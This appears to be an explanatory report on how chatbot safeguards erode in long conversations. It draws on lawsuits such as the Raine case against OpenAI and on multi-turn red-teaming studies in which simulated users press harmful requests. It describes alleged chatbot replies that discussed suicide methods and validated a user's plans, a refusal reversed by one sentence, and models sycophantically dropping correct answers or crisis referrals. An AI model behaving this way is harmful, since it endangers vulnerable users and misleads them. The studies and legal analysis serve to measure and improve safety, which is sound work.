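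The dates also limit what the rule changes can explain. The first change came four months before Adam Raine's regular use began, so it can't explain a decline during that use. It could explain poor replies from the start, although the December reply arguably fell short of the new rules too, since it neither encouraged him to seek support nor offered crisis resources. The second change came in February, partway through his use, and the family says his use soared afterwards. But by the family's own account ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January, so the second change at most made an existing failure worse.

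A change in a written rule may also reach users on a different date from its publication, because the model's replies change only after OpenAI trains it or alters its instructions. A loosened rule should affect many users at about the same time, however long their conversations are, while erosion should depend on each user's own conversation history. OpenAI could test the family's claim by comparing replies to similar messages from many users in the weeks before and after a new model version.

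The complaint cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" to support its account of the model's flattery. But that statement was about an update released in late April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it doesn't describe the version he used.

### Which explanation the facts favour

The amended complaint first presents OpenAI's admission about long conversations as proof of a known and concealed defect. It cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in multi-turn tests. The multi-turn tests also used harder requests, so length alone may not explain the drop. Later, the complaint calls "multi-turn degradation" a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule, and says ChatGPT often gave no warning "even in a first exchange".

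Both claims can be true, since a safeguard that is weak at the start can get weaker, but they support different legal arguments. If OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened and told nobody, the family has a stronger claim for failure to warn. A deliberate decision to drop a rule better supports a claim that the design itself was at fault. OpenAI benefits if the user got around safeguards that were otherwise sound. Both sides' explanations deserve some suspicion because each side has a legal interest in its own.

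The quoted exchanges fit a safeguard that was unreliable throughout better than one that worked well and then decayed. The December reply and the claim about first exchanges suggest a gap in coverage from the beginning. The exchange around March 21 only partly supports OpenAI's argument about disguised intentions, because ChatGPT had raised the fictional purpose itself and a single sentence was enough to reverse its refusal. Crisis resources and medical warnings still appeared in late March, so the safeguard had not disappeared. If every reply carried a substantial risk of failure, exposure alone could produce this alternation between safe and unsafe replies.

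Some evidence also points to erosion. On March 10, ChatGPT correctly described what he told it as suicidal ideation. By April, according to the complaint, it was treating his death as settled and his plans as reasonable. His messages had become more explicit, which should have made the danger easier to recognise, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the later replies. Months of accumulated conversation and stored memories may well have contributed. To prove this, OpenAI would have to rerun the April messages without that history.

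### How other cases compare

Unusually, a public filing in the Raine case describes a safeguard working and then failing on almost the same request. Other suits give less detail about individual replies, but some put the alleged failure at a different point.

Some of the seven suits that plaintiffs filed against OpenAI in November 2025 center on a sudden change in the product. *Brooks v. OpenAI, Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario who survived. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work tasks, and it served as a tool for nearly two years until, he alleges, it changed without warning. If erosion depended only on the total amount of use, trouble should have built up over those two years. An update would fit the timing better, as would a shift from work tasks to a different kind of conversation. The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024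 seems too early to be the change he describes.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, similarly allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The AI Incident Database dates the incident to July 2025, and its title for the entry includes the phrase "during extended conversations". The new model and the long conversations are therefore both possible explanations, and the order of events alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

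Safeguard failures are also hard to identify when a user has delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a conversation about suicide, a reader can check whether a reply named a helpline, but there is no equally simple check for a reply that goes along with a false belief. Many such replies may look harmless individually but together amount to a serious failure, which makes it hard to say when the safeguard first failed.

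The case of Mathias Habib suggests that chatbot use can be dangerous without being extreme. He was 15 and lived in Lebanon, and his lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems. They allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In a press release by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups bringing the suit, his father describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", while one of the lawyers describes "months of philosophical conversations". Both can be accurate, but the second makes the exposure sound much heavier. His father also told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). That suggests a theme carried over from one session to the next, but without the length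 of the sessions, the count doesn't show that the theme grew stronger.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in the same week of October 2026, allege that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Both are recovering, so they can explain what they meant by their messages and what else was happening in their lives.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a different kind of product, an app called Character.AI for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used the app for about ten months. The case is more about emotional attachment and role-play than about a chatbot that gradually stopped refusing requests.

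| Case | Length of use | Did a safeguard work early? | When it is said to have failed | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | About seven months | Sometimes, but not in the reply to the first quoted disclosure | From December 2024, with some safe replies until April | GPT-4o | Coordinated in California |
| Garcia | About ten months | None alleged | Over months of role-play | Character.AI | Settled in 2026 |
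| Shamblin | Before and after the move to GPT-4o | No specific example | After the upgrade | GPT-4o | Coordinated in California |
| Brooks | Nearly two years before the alleged change | Work tasks gave it little to respond to | Suddenly | GPT-4o | Coordinated in California |
| Soelberg | At least several weeks | No specific example | In the weeks before the deaths | GPT-4o | State and federal suits |
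| Habib | A few conversations over three months | No specific example | During the philosophical conversations | ChatGPT | Filed October 2026 |
| Hill and Works | Several months | No specific example | Over several months | ChatGPT | Filed October 2026 |

Another suit, *Gray v. OpenAI*, concerns Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man who died in the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The date is more relevant to warnings than to how safeguards weaken, because OpenAI can't argue that it was still unaware of the problem.

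### What the courts have decided

The rulings so far mostly concern procedure and legal categories. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including those involving Raine, Shamblin, Brooks, Gray and the estate of Soelberg's mother. Matthew Raine opposed coordination. The order stayed all twelve cases until a coordinating trial judge took over. It also barred motions over the exchange of evidence in the meantime. These measures delayed the process most likely to give experts complete chat logs.

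In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated the state case, so the ruling didn't depend on what ChatGPT had written to Soelberg.

The Garcia case produced a more substantial decision in 2025, when a federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The court treated Character.AI as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). But a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. No jury decided whether they were, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The decision gives later plaintiffs a reason to blame identifiable features, such as memory or a deleted rule. OpenAI calls ChatGPT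 a "software-based service", a description that could help it avoid product liability altogether.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that it used flattery and imitated human emotion to build dependency. Such dependency could raise the risk of safeguard erosion simply by keeping people in long conversations.

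### Why the cases can't show how common erosion is

Lawyers bring cases because someone came to harm. A person who felt better after an equally long conversation has no reason to sue, and neither does someone who ignored a dangerous reply. The lawsuits therefore can't show what share of long conversations go wrong or whether short ones are safer.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about one million people a week at the 700 million weekly users it claimed in August 2025. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The amended Raine complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. A dozen lawsuits are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of either group.

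The complaints are also not independent of one another. The August 2025 Raine complaint lists many design features that allegedly created dependency, and the lawyers who sought to coordinate the later suits repeated that list word for word. Tech Justice Law worked on both documents. *Carrier v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2026), which Kristie Carrier filed in June over the death of her daughter Alice, makes the same seven legal claims as the Raine suit. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the eight states' complaints. Lawyers often reuse successful drafts, which is not improper. But when ten complaints describe the same mechanism, they may reflect one legal theory that several families adopted, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries.

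Selection also biases the excerpts. The amended Raine complaint quotes many of ChatGPT's harmful replies at length, but it replaces the safe reply from around March 21 with a short bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and gave crisis resources. This is normal advocacy, but a researcher measuring erosion needs the safe replies as much as the unsafe ones. OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals has the opposite bias, because it leaves out what ChatGPT wrote after each one.

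### What a full log could establish

An excerpt can prove that a harmful reply occurred. With a full log, an analyst could also measure how often such replies occurred and whether they became more common. The analyst could collect every message in which a user plainly stated an intention to die and have clinicians judge each reply without seeing its date. The Raine complaint quotes several such messages from March and April alone, so comparing replies over time looks feasible in at least one case.

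The log would also need to record where each session began, which model version wrote each reply and what the memory feature supplied, because different causes should leave different patterns. If safe replies became rarer towards the end of each session and recovered at the start of the next, the current conversation was probably weakening the safeguard. If safe replies stayed rare in new sessions, stored memories could be responsible, or the user's own messages could have changed. A sudden drop in safe replies on the day of an update, in both short and long sessions, would suggest that the developer's update was the cause.

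These patterns could still mislead. Someone may open a new session for homework but stay in an old one to talk about suicide, so the sessions would differ in subject as well as length. Late-night requests may also differ from afternoon ones. A complete log would help here too, because OpenAI could rerun messages from late in a conversation with different parts of the history removed.

To find out whether long conversations make harm more likely, researchers would need logs from people who disclosed suicidal thoughts and came to no harm, some after long conversations and some after short ones. OpenAI holds such logs, but using them would raise serious privacy concerns. The comparison would also be imperfect, because people in deeper distress may both talk to a chatbot for longer and face a higher risk of suicide regardless of how it replies.

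## Experiments that follow safety turn by turn

Researchers outside the AI companies rarely see complete chat logs, so they generate their own conversations. In the most common design, one language model plays a user with a fixed goal, the chatbot under test replies, and a third model, the judge, labels or scores every reply. The researchers repeat this many times and calculate the safe-response rate at each depth, meaning each position in the conversation. Simulated users can't come to harm, so researchers can run conversations that would be unethical with people at risk.

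Plotting the safe-response rate against depth largely avoids the problem of exposure. A chatbot whose replies are equally likely to be safe at every turn produces a flat line however long the conversation is, so a falling line means that later replies are less safe than earlier ones.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis applied this design to unusually long conversations. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. One copy of each model acted as the chatbot, and another acted as a user who kept pressing a harmful request, either for medical advice or for information about weapons. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled each message safe or unsafe.

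For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis built complete trees. The chatbot wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each of those, and so on down to depth 11, which is the chatbot's sixth reply. They built ten trees for each model and request, each with 2,048 paths. A tree doubles in size with each message, so it soon becomes too big to extend. To reach depth 101, the chatbot's 51st reply, they instead sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

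| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline started around depth 3 or 4 and became more gradual later. The starting rates are rough because each is based on only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees, so 85% means 17 out of 20. But the drops that follow are much too large for the small sample to explain.

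The falling rate can't come from exposure alone, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots became steadily more likely to fail. If a chatbot had a constant 10% chance of its first failure at each reply and kept failing after that, its safe-response rate would fall to 53% by the sixth reply. Some of the early figures closely resemble this pattern. By the 51st reply, however, such a chatbot would have almost no safe replies left, and the real models still had 15–44%. Some conversations must therefore have recovered or held out much longer than others.

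Some evidence suggests that the chance of a first failure did rise. In four of the six combinations, every first reply was safe. For the share of conversations still safe to fall to 61% or less by the sixth reply, the chance of a first failure must have averaged at least 9% per reply over the five later replies. But the later messages were follow-ups rather than repeats of the opening request, so the first and later replies aren't strictly comparable.

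The replies kept getting worse even as the simulated user's messages became safer. After depths 30 to 40, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of those messages safe for much of the remaining conversation. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the conversation history caused this, since earlier requests, concessions and unsafe replies stay in the context window. A user who has already obtained an unsafe answer can also ask a mild follow-up and get more unsafe content. In that case the chatbot's earlier failure would matter more than the length of the conversation.

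Salmani and Lewis call the study a proof of concept. It uses one judge, which they didn't check against human raters, and only two harmful requests, so it can't show how common such declines are. It also can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of the user's persistence.

### Medical and child-safety benchmarks

Benchmarks that cover more models and requests use much shorter conversations. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 conversations in Japanese, each with three user messages. The conversations were based on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Two judge models scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

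That fall is hard to interpret because the conversations typically start with a harmless question and end with an explicitly harmful one, so a chatbot whose safeguards never weakened could still score worse on the third message than on the first. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, while several models specialised for medicine were below 4 by the third reply. Specialisation itself seems to explain some of the low scores. One medical model averaged 4.85, compared with 6.40 for the general model it was built from.

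In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) studied chatbot replies to children. A model played a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in each of 100 scenarios. A judge scored the replies of 13 models from 1 to 5 for safety, suitability for the child's age, emotional support and other qualities. Scores fell by as much as 0.959 points, but that figure compares the first reply with the worst of the next four, so it would usually show a drop even if quality only varied at random.

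The trend across all five replies is a better measure. Scores fell clearly for several models, most of them small, and stayed nearly flat for stronger ones such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling the chatbot the child's age raised its scores but did not significantly slow the decline. Most of the decline came from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support rather than from more harmful content. A stock refusal still lets down a frightened child, but a judge that checked only for harmful content would have missed this part of the decline.

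*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would stand by a correct medical answer. Each model first chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question. The researchers then suggested the remaining wrong answers one at a time and asked whether the model wanted to switch. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models chose the right answer and kept it to the end 41% of the time on average, compared with 57% accuracy when they saw all the options at once. GPT-5.2's score fell by less than one percentage point, while Qwen 3 32B's fell from 70% to 6%.

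This measure can never rise, because a question counts as lost once the model switches its answer. A model with a constant 10% chance of switching at each suggestion would keep 73% of its answers after three suggestions, so part of the decline comes from repeated chances to switch.

In another version the correct response was "none of the above", which is closer to a refusal because the model has to reject everything the user offers. GPT-5.2 held this position to the end on 69.5% of the licensing questions, compared with 89.8% when it had a right answer to defend. The 17 models averaged 25%. Guo and colleagues describe this as a loss of 32 points, but their baseline is the models' accuracy at picking right answers, a different task.

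### Simulated users in suicidal crisis

Unlike those experiments, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user at risk of suicide. The study ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 current chatbots. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten successive suggestions of outside help and then changed the subject.

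In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, and almost all of these recommendations named a specific resource. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

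I would not describe an immediate stop as erosion, because it happens at the start of the conversation and seems to be a response to what the user said. It is also not obvious that a chatbot should repeat the same advice ten times. The four Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about it once the subject had changed. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. A simple count of referrals would rank Gemini far above Claude, but many clinicians might not.

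The end of the script provides some evidence against simple forgetting. After the user had moved on to medieval history, the chatbot still recommended outside help again in 54% of conversations. The odds of this were about ten times higher if the user had expressed an intention to act than if they had expressed a passive wish to be dead, so the original disclosure was still affecting replies after the subject had changed.

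Newer versions were less persistent than older ones in all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues could compare. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. The researchers could not tell why, and developers may have intended some of the change.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user's reaction affects a chatbot's later replies. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios involving teenagers, and a model acted them out with 18 chatbots for up to 20 exchanges (a user message and its reply). When a chatbot set a limit or suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. The copies had identical histories up to that point, so the length of the history could not explain any difference between them.

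When the teenager pushed back on a limit, the failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 points on medication advice. When the teenager declined outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. Adding a system prompt with the user's age and a set of safety rules cut the increase on emotional dependence to 1.6 points, but pushback still raised the failure rate on diagnosis by 9.9 points. The chatbots failed on indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt, which looks more like a gap in what the safeguards cover than erosion.

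In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users wrote over WhatsApp to medical chatbots built to sort urgent cases from minor ones. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then immediately withdrew that advice when the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information.

The effect of a chatbot's own mistakes is harder to measure. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania and other conditions. The chatbots' concerning behaviour generally increased over up to ten exchanges, most steeply for mania and psychosis, though some conversations got worse and then recovered.

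The researchers then went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and continued both versions. The chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on a ten-point scale in the corrected version. The effect was small, but it is good evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse, because the two versions were the same up to that reply.

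### Where safety held or improved

Safety doesn't always decline. Weilnhammer and colleagues found almost no concerning behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4.5, even when they replaced the simulated user and the judge with a model from another company. When Hadeliya and colleagues added filler text to harmful tasks, GPT-5's very high refusal rate did not fall.

In other experiments, chatbots became better at recognising danger as the conversation went on. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages came from an invented user whose odd experiences gradually developed into psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated how each model understood his condition. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat it as a possible clinical problem between days 3 and 6 and mostly continued to. Six others, including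 GPT-4o, did so only from day 21 onwards, and four never did.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found a similar improvement. The odds that a model acknowledged the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, as the user disclosed more risk factors.

These improvements may be a poor measure of how well safeguards hold up, because the later messages contained more evidence of danger. A chatbot that noticed nothing on day 3 but something on day 25 may have needed a more obvious sign. Still, the results explain why experiments on conversation length have produced conflicting results. A long conversation can give a chatbot more information about the user and more pressure to give in. Salmani and Lewis mostly added pressure, while Sterna and colleagues mostly added information.

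A model can also recognize that a user is unwell without intervening. By day 21, GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical view of the psychotic user, but it never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared users in similar distress with and without delusional beliefs. Proprietary models intervened more often as the distress grew, while two smaller open models almost never intervened when the user was delusional. Yet when models were told to assess the user's distress before replying, they rated it as at least moderate in most of the delusional messages late in the conversations.

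### How reliable the judges are

If a judge mislabels replies at random, at the same rate at every depth, its errors will hide part of a decline in safety rather than create one. With a 10% error rate, for example, a real fall from 100% safe to 50% safe would look like a fall from 90% to 50%. Errors that change with depth are more serious. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a judge given the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly adversarial content and become stricter about late replies. If that were the main cause of their falling curve, I would expect the judge to have become stricter about the user's late messages too, but it labelled more of them safe.

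Some of the other studies checked their judges against people. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. The judge's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at only 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but neither was precise.

Mock and colleagues report that their judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases. Most of those cases concerned whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation. When a criterion did apply, agreement on how well the chatbot had met it was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, based on only 58 cases.

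The two judges in *JMedEthicBench* disagreed fairly often about individual replies, with a correlation of 0.64, but their average scores for whole models correlated at 0.98 because random disagreements cancel out over thousands of replies. A safe-response curve can therefore be reliable even when the individual labels behind it are not. Unreliable labels do, however, make it hard to use a judge to find the exact reply at which a safeguard first failed.

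Human raters have the same trouble when the question is vague. Sterna and colleagues first asked raters to mark when a model told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help, and agreement was close to chance. Agreement became high only after the researchers split this behavior into two precisely defined categories.

The way researchers combine labels can also make results depend again on how many chances a chatbot has to fail. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users at different stages of a suicidal crisis and gave a conversation the worst rating for intervention if any reply raised a red flag. Longer conversations would get that rating more often even if the chatbot stayed equally safe throughout. Mock and colleagues' headline failure rate has a similar feature, because it counts a chatbot as failing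 a criterion in a scenario if the chatbot fails it in any branch.

### A persistent adversary and a person in distress

The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment keeps trying to get a harmful answer until it succeeds. Someone in a suicidal crisis may want company or relief, and may never ask for anything that a chatbot should refuse. Safety then depends on whether the chatbot detects the danger and brings up help without being asked. A model could be very good at refusing and bad at this, or the other way round.

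In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with three chatbots. In one version, the patient's distress followed a planned course regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the other, the patient looked for weaknesses in each reply and pressed on them. The two versions led to similar rates of boundary violations. The most common violation was promising that everything would certainly be fine. The first violation came after an average of 9.21 exchanges with the planned patients and 4.64 with the probing ones.

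Deliberate probing made the chatbots fail sooner, but they failed about as often without it. Even the planned patients were designed to push a chatbot towards a violation, so they differ from ordinary people in distress. The average of 9.21 does not by itself show erosion, because a chatbot with a constant 4% chance of a violation at each reply would have nearly the same average, 9.2 exchanges, for violations that occurred within 20 exchanges.

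The results from the suicide scripts suggest that a distressed user can weaken a crisis response without trying to. Declining a helpline is normal for a person in crisis, and several chatbots stopped giving referrals after the user did so. Declining once may be enough to prevent any further offer of help, whereas an adversary may need many attempts to get past a refusal.

Salmani and Lewis's figures of 15–44% come from fairly small models without the classifiers, routing and other protections of a commercial product, so they don't estimate how often ChatGPT would respond safely to a suicidal user after 50 replies. The figures are more relevant to someone who keeps returning to a request the chatbot has refused, as the Raine family alleges their son did, than to someone who mentions a loss in passing and then talks about something else.

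Tests of leading models are closer to everyday use, but most go through the API, the connection that software developers use, instead of the app. The API usually leaves out the app's system prompt, and adding a system prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9% in tests by Mock and colleagues. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is unusual in comparing API replies with replies from the chat interfaces that people use.

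The experiments are also limited by length, as nearly all of these conversations would fit into an evening and none includes months of stored memories. This is partly for practical reasons. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validated a test of this kind, capped its 90 conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise clinicians' rating time. Simulated users may also run out of things to say. In pilot runs for the companion chatbot study, most conversations had settled by about turn 15. Real users have new events to talk about, and their moods change between sessions.

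### Isolating the effect of length

To find out whether length itself weakens a safeguard, researchers would have to send the same final message after different histories. A clear statement of suicidal intent would work well as the final message, because the right response includes a crisis referral whatever came before. At least four histories are necessary:

| History before the final message | What it would show |
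|---|---|
| Short and harmless | The starting level of safety |
| Long and harmless | The effect of length alone |
| Short and distressed | The effect of distress alone |
| Long and distressed | Whether length does more damage when the user is distressed |

If safe replies became rarer after both long histories, length itself would be a cause. If they became rarer only after the long, distressed history, the cause would be prolonged distress, and a test that used only harmless filler would miss the problem.

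The researchers would have to write all the histories in advance and make the two long ones equal in length. The chatbot's earlier replies should all be safe, because a bad one could affect the result by itself. The researchers could measure that effect with a second set of histories, identical except for one bad reply. The judge should see the final exchange without the history, so that it can't grade late replies more harshly. Clinicians should check a sample from each group.

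The test would also need an ordinary question as a comparison, in case long histories make the model worse at everything. In Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-nano refused more of the harmful tasks when given 200,000 tokens of filler, but its score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used parts of this design in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, which tested how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media, they took measurements at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest models, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. But the whole conversation history was about the delusion, so longer conversations also contained more delusional content. Comparing these results with those from a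 harmless history of the same length would separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Researchers need more runs to detect smaller changes. They would need about 45 runs with each history for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe replies from 98% to 80%, and about 430 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%.

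## Explanations for why long conversations weaken safeguards

Salmani and Lewis suggest two reasons for the fall in safe replies, sycophancy and uneven attention to long texts, but tested neither. Other researchers have tested individual causes, but mostly on tasks such as arithmetic or following a style instruction rather than on conversations with someone in crisis.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot at message 20 that she intends to end her life, and the chatbot responds well. At message 400, she asks how to find a new home for her cat. Giving away a pet can be a warning sign in someone who has talked of suicide, though most people who ask this question are in no danger. A good reply would ask how she is and mention help again. If the messages average 150 words, the whole conversation is about 80,000 tokens and fits in a 128,000-token context window. The chatbot could therefore miss the danger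 even with message 20 still in its input.

### Safety training on short exchanges

In much of safety training, a model answers a prompt, people or another model score the reply, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Salmani and Lewis note that most of these procedures use short examples. The model learns to name a crisis line when a statement of suicidal intent is nearly all the text it has. After 400 messages, the same statement is a tiny part of the input, and the input as a whole is unlike most of the training examples, so the learned behaviour may not carry over.

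*DIAL* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting how strongly a model's replies express a chosen concept, provides indirect support. The method was trained only on single replies, and it worked less well on turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked alone. Training on long contexts reduced the drop, but a variant of the method still lost the concept from turn 2 after the same training, so longer training examples are not always enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in long autonomous runs, where models retained instructions less reliably until OpenAI trained them to do so.

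If safeguards weaken because chatbots are trained on short conversations, the safeguards should weaken even after a long, harmless conversation in which the chatbot has made no mistakes. The fix is to train on long conversations, but its success would not prove this explanation, because such training could also counter several other causes by teaching a model to look back at early messages or to reverse a bad reply.

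### Early instructions that lose influence

Research on this explanation began with system prompts. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one telling it to always reply in French. At each round, they swapped in a test question to check whether the chatbot still obeyed. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own instructions less and less over eight rounds and began to follow the other copy's.

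Li and colleagues proposed that the cause is attention, the set of weights a model gives to each piece of earlier text when it chooses a word. The weights add up to 1 and the system prompt stays the same length, so its share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Dilution alone would have lowered it smoothly with every new word. Li and colleagues argue that the user's messages cause most of the decline because they introduce text unlike the system prompt, while the chatbot's own words stay close to it.

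Li and colleagues tested a fix that increases the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbot followed its instructions better but did worse on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, especially late in the conversation. Both results show that making early text more prominent can restore its influence, but they don't prove that fading attention caused the original decline. Li and colleagues call that explanation a hypothesis.

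Newer models can do much better. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots 12 facts and rules, then sent 400 to 800 words of distracting text on every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 right after about 140 turns, when its test ended, and a DeepSeek model had them right after 200. This is good evidence that chatbots don't inevitably forget. But the researchers kept asking for summaries or answers that depended on the 12 items, so the chatbot often restated them, which usually left a recent copy in the conversation. When a user discloses suicidal intent once and changes the subject, nothing prompts the chatbot to restate it. Recalling a fact on request is also easier than noticing, unprompted, that it changes the meaning of a later question about a cat.

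The decline may also level off. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the word choices of three small or mid-sized open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. Over about ten turns, the gap fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing without limit. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered that level, by about 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ten turns are too few to predict what happens after 400 messages, and a steady level could still be unsafe.

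If the chatbot replies unsafely because the disclosure in message 20 has lost influence, repeating it just before message 400 should restore a safe reply, even with the rest of the history unchanged. The safety of the reply should also depend more on how much text follows message 20 than on what the chatbot wrote in that text.

### Consistency with earlier concessions

Language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and most texts are internally consistent. If a chatbot has treated a dangerous subject as acceptable in earlier replies, another such reply becomes a likely continuation.

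*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated this effect from the effect of length. Each model received a list that assigned a number to each word, and on each turn it had to add the number for a new word to a running total. The researchers then edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

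Other studies found the same tendency on exam questions. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models took a science test, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated an error that the user or the chatbot had already made in the conversation. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) measured how hard such errors are to correct. A note naming the right answer fixed 80.2% of wrong answers when the model had no earlier turn, but only 23.3% when the conversation included its own earlier reasoning. Part of that gap existed even without the note, because models shown their earlier reasoning also corrected themselves less often on their own.

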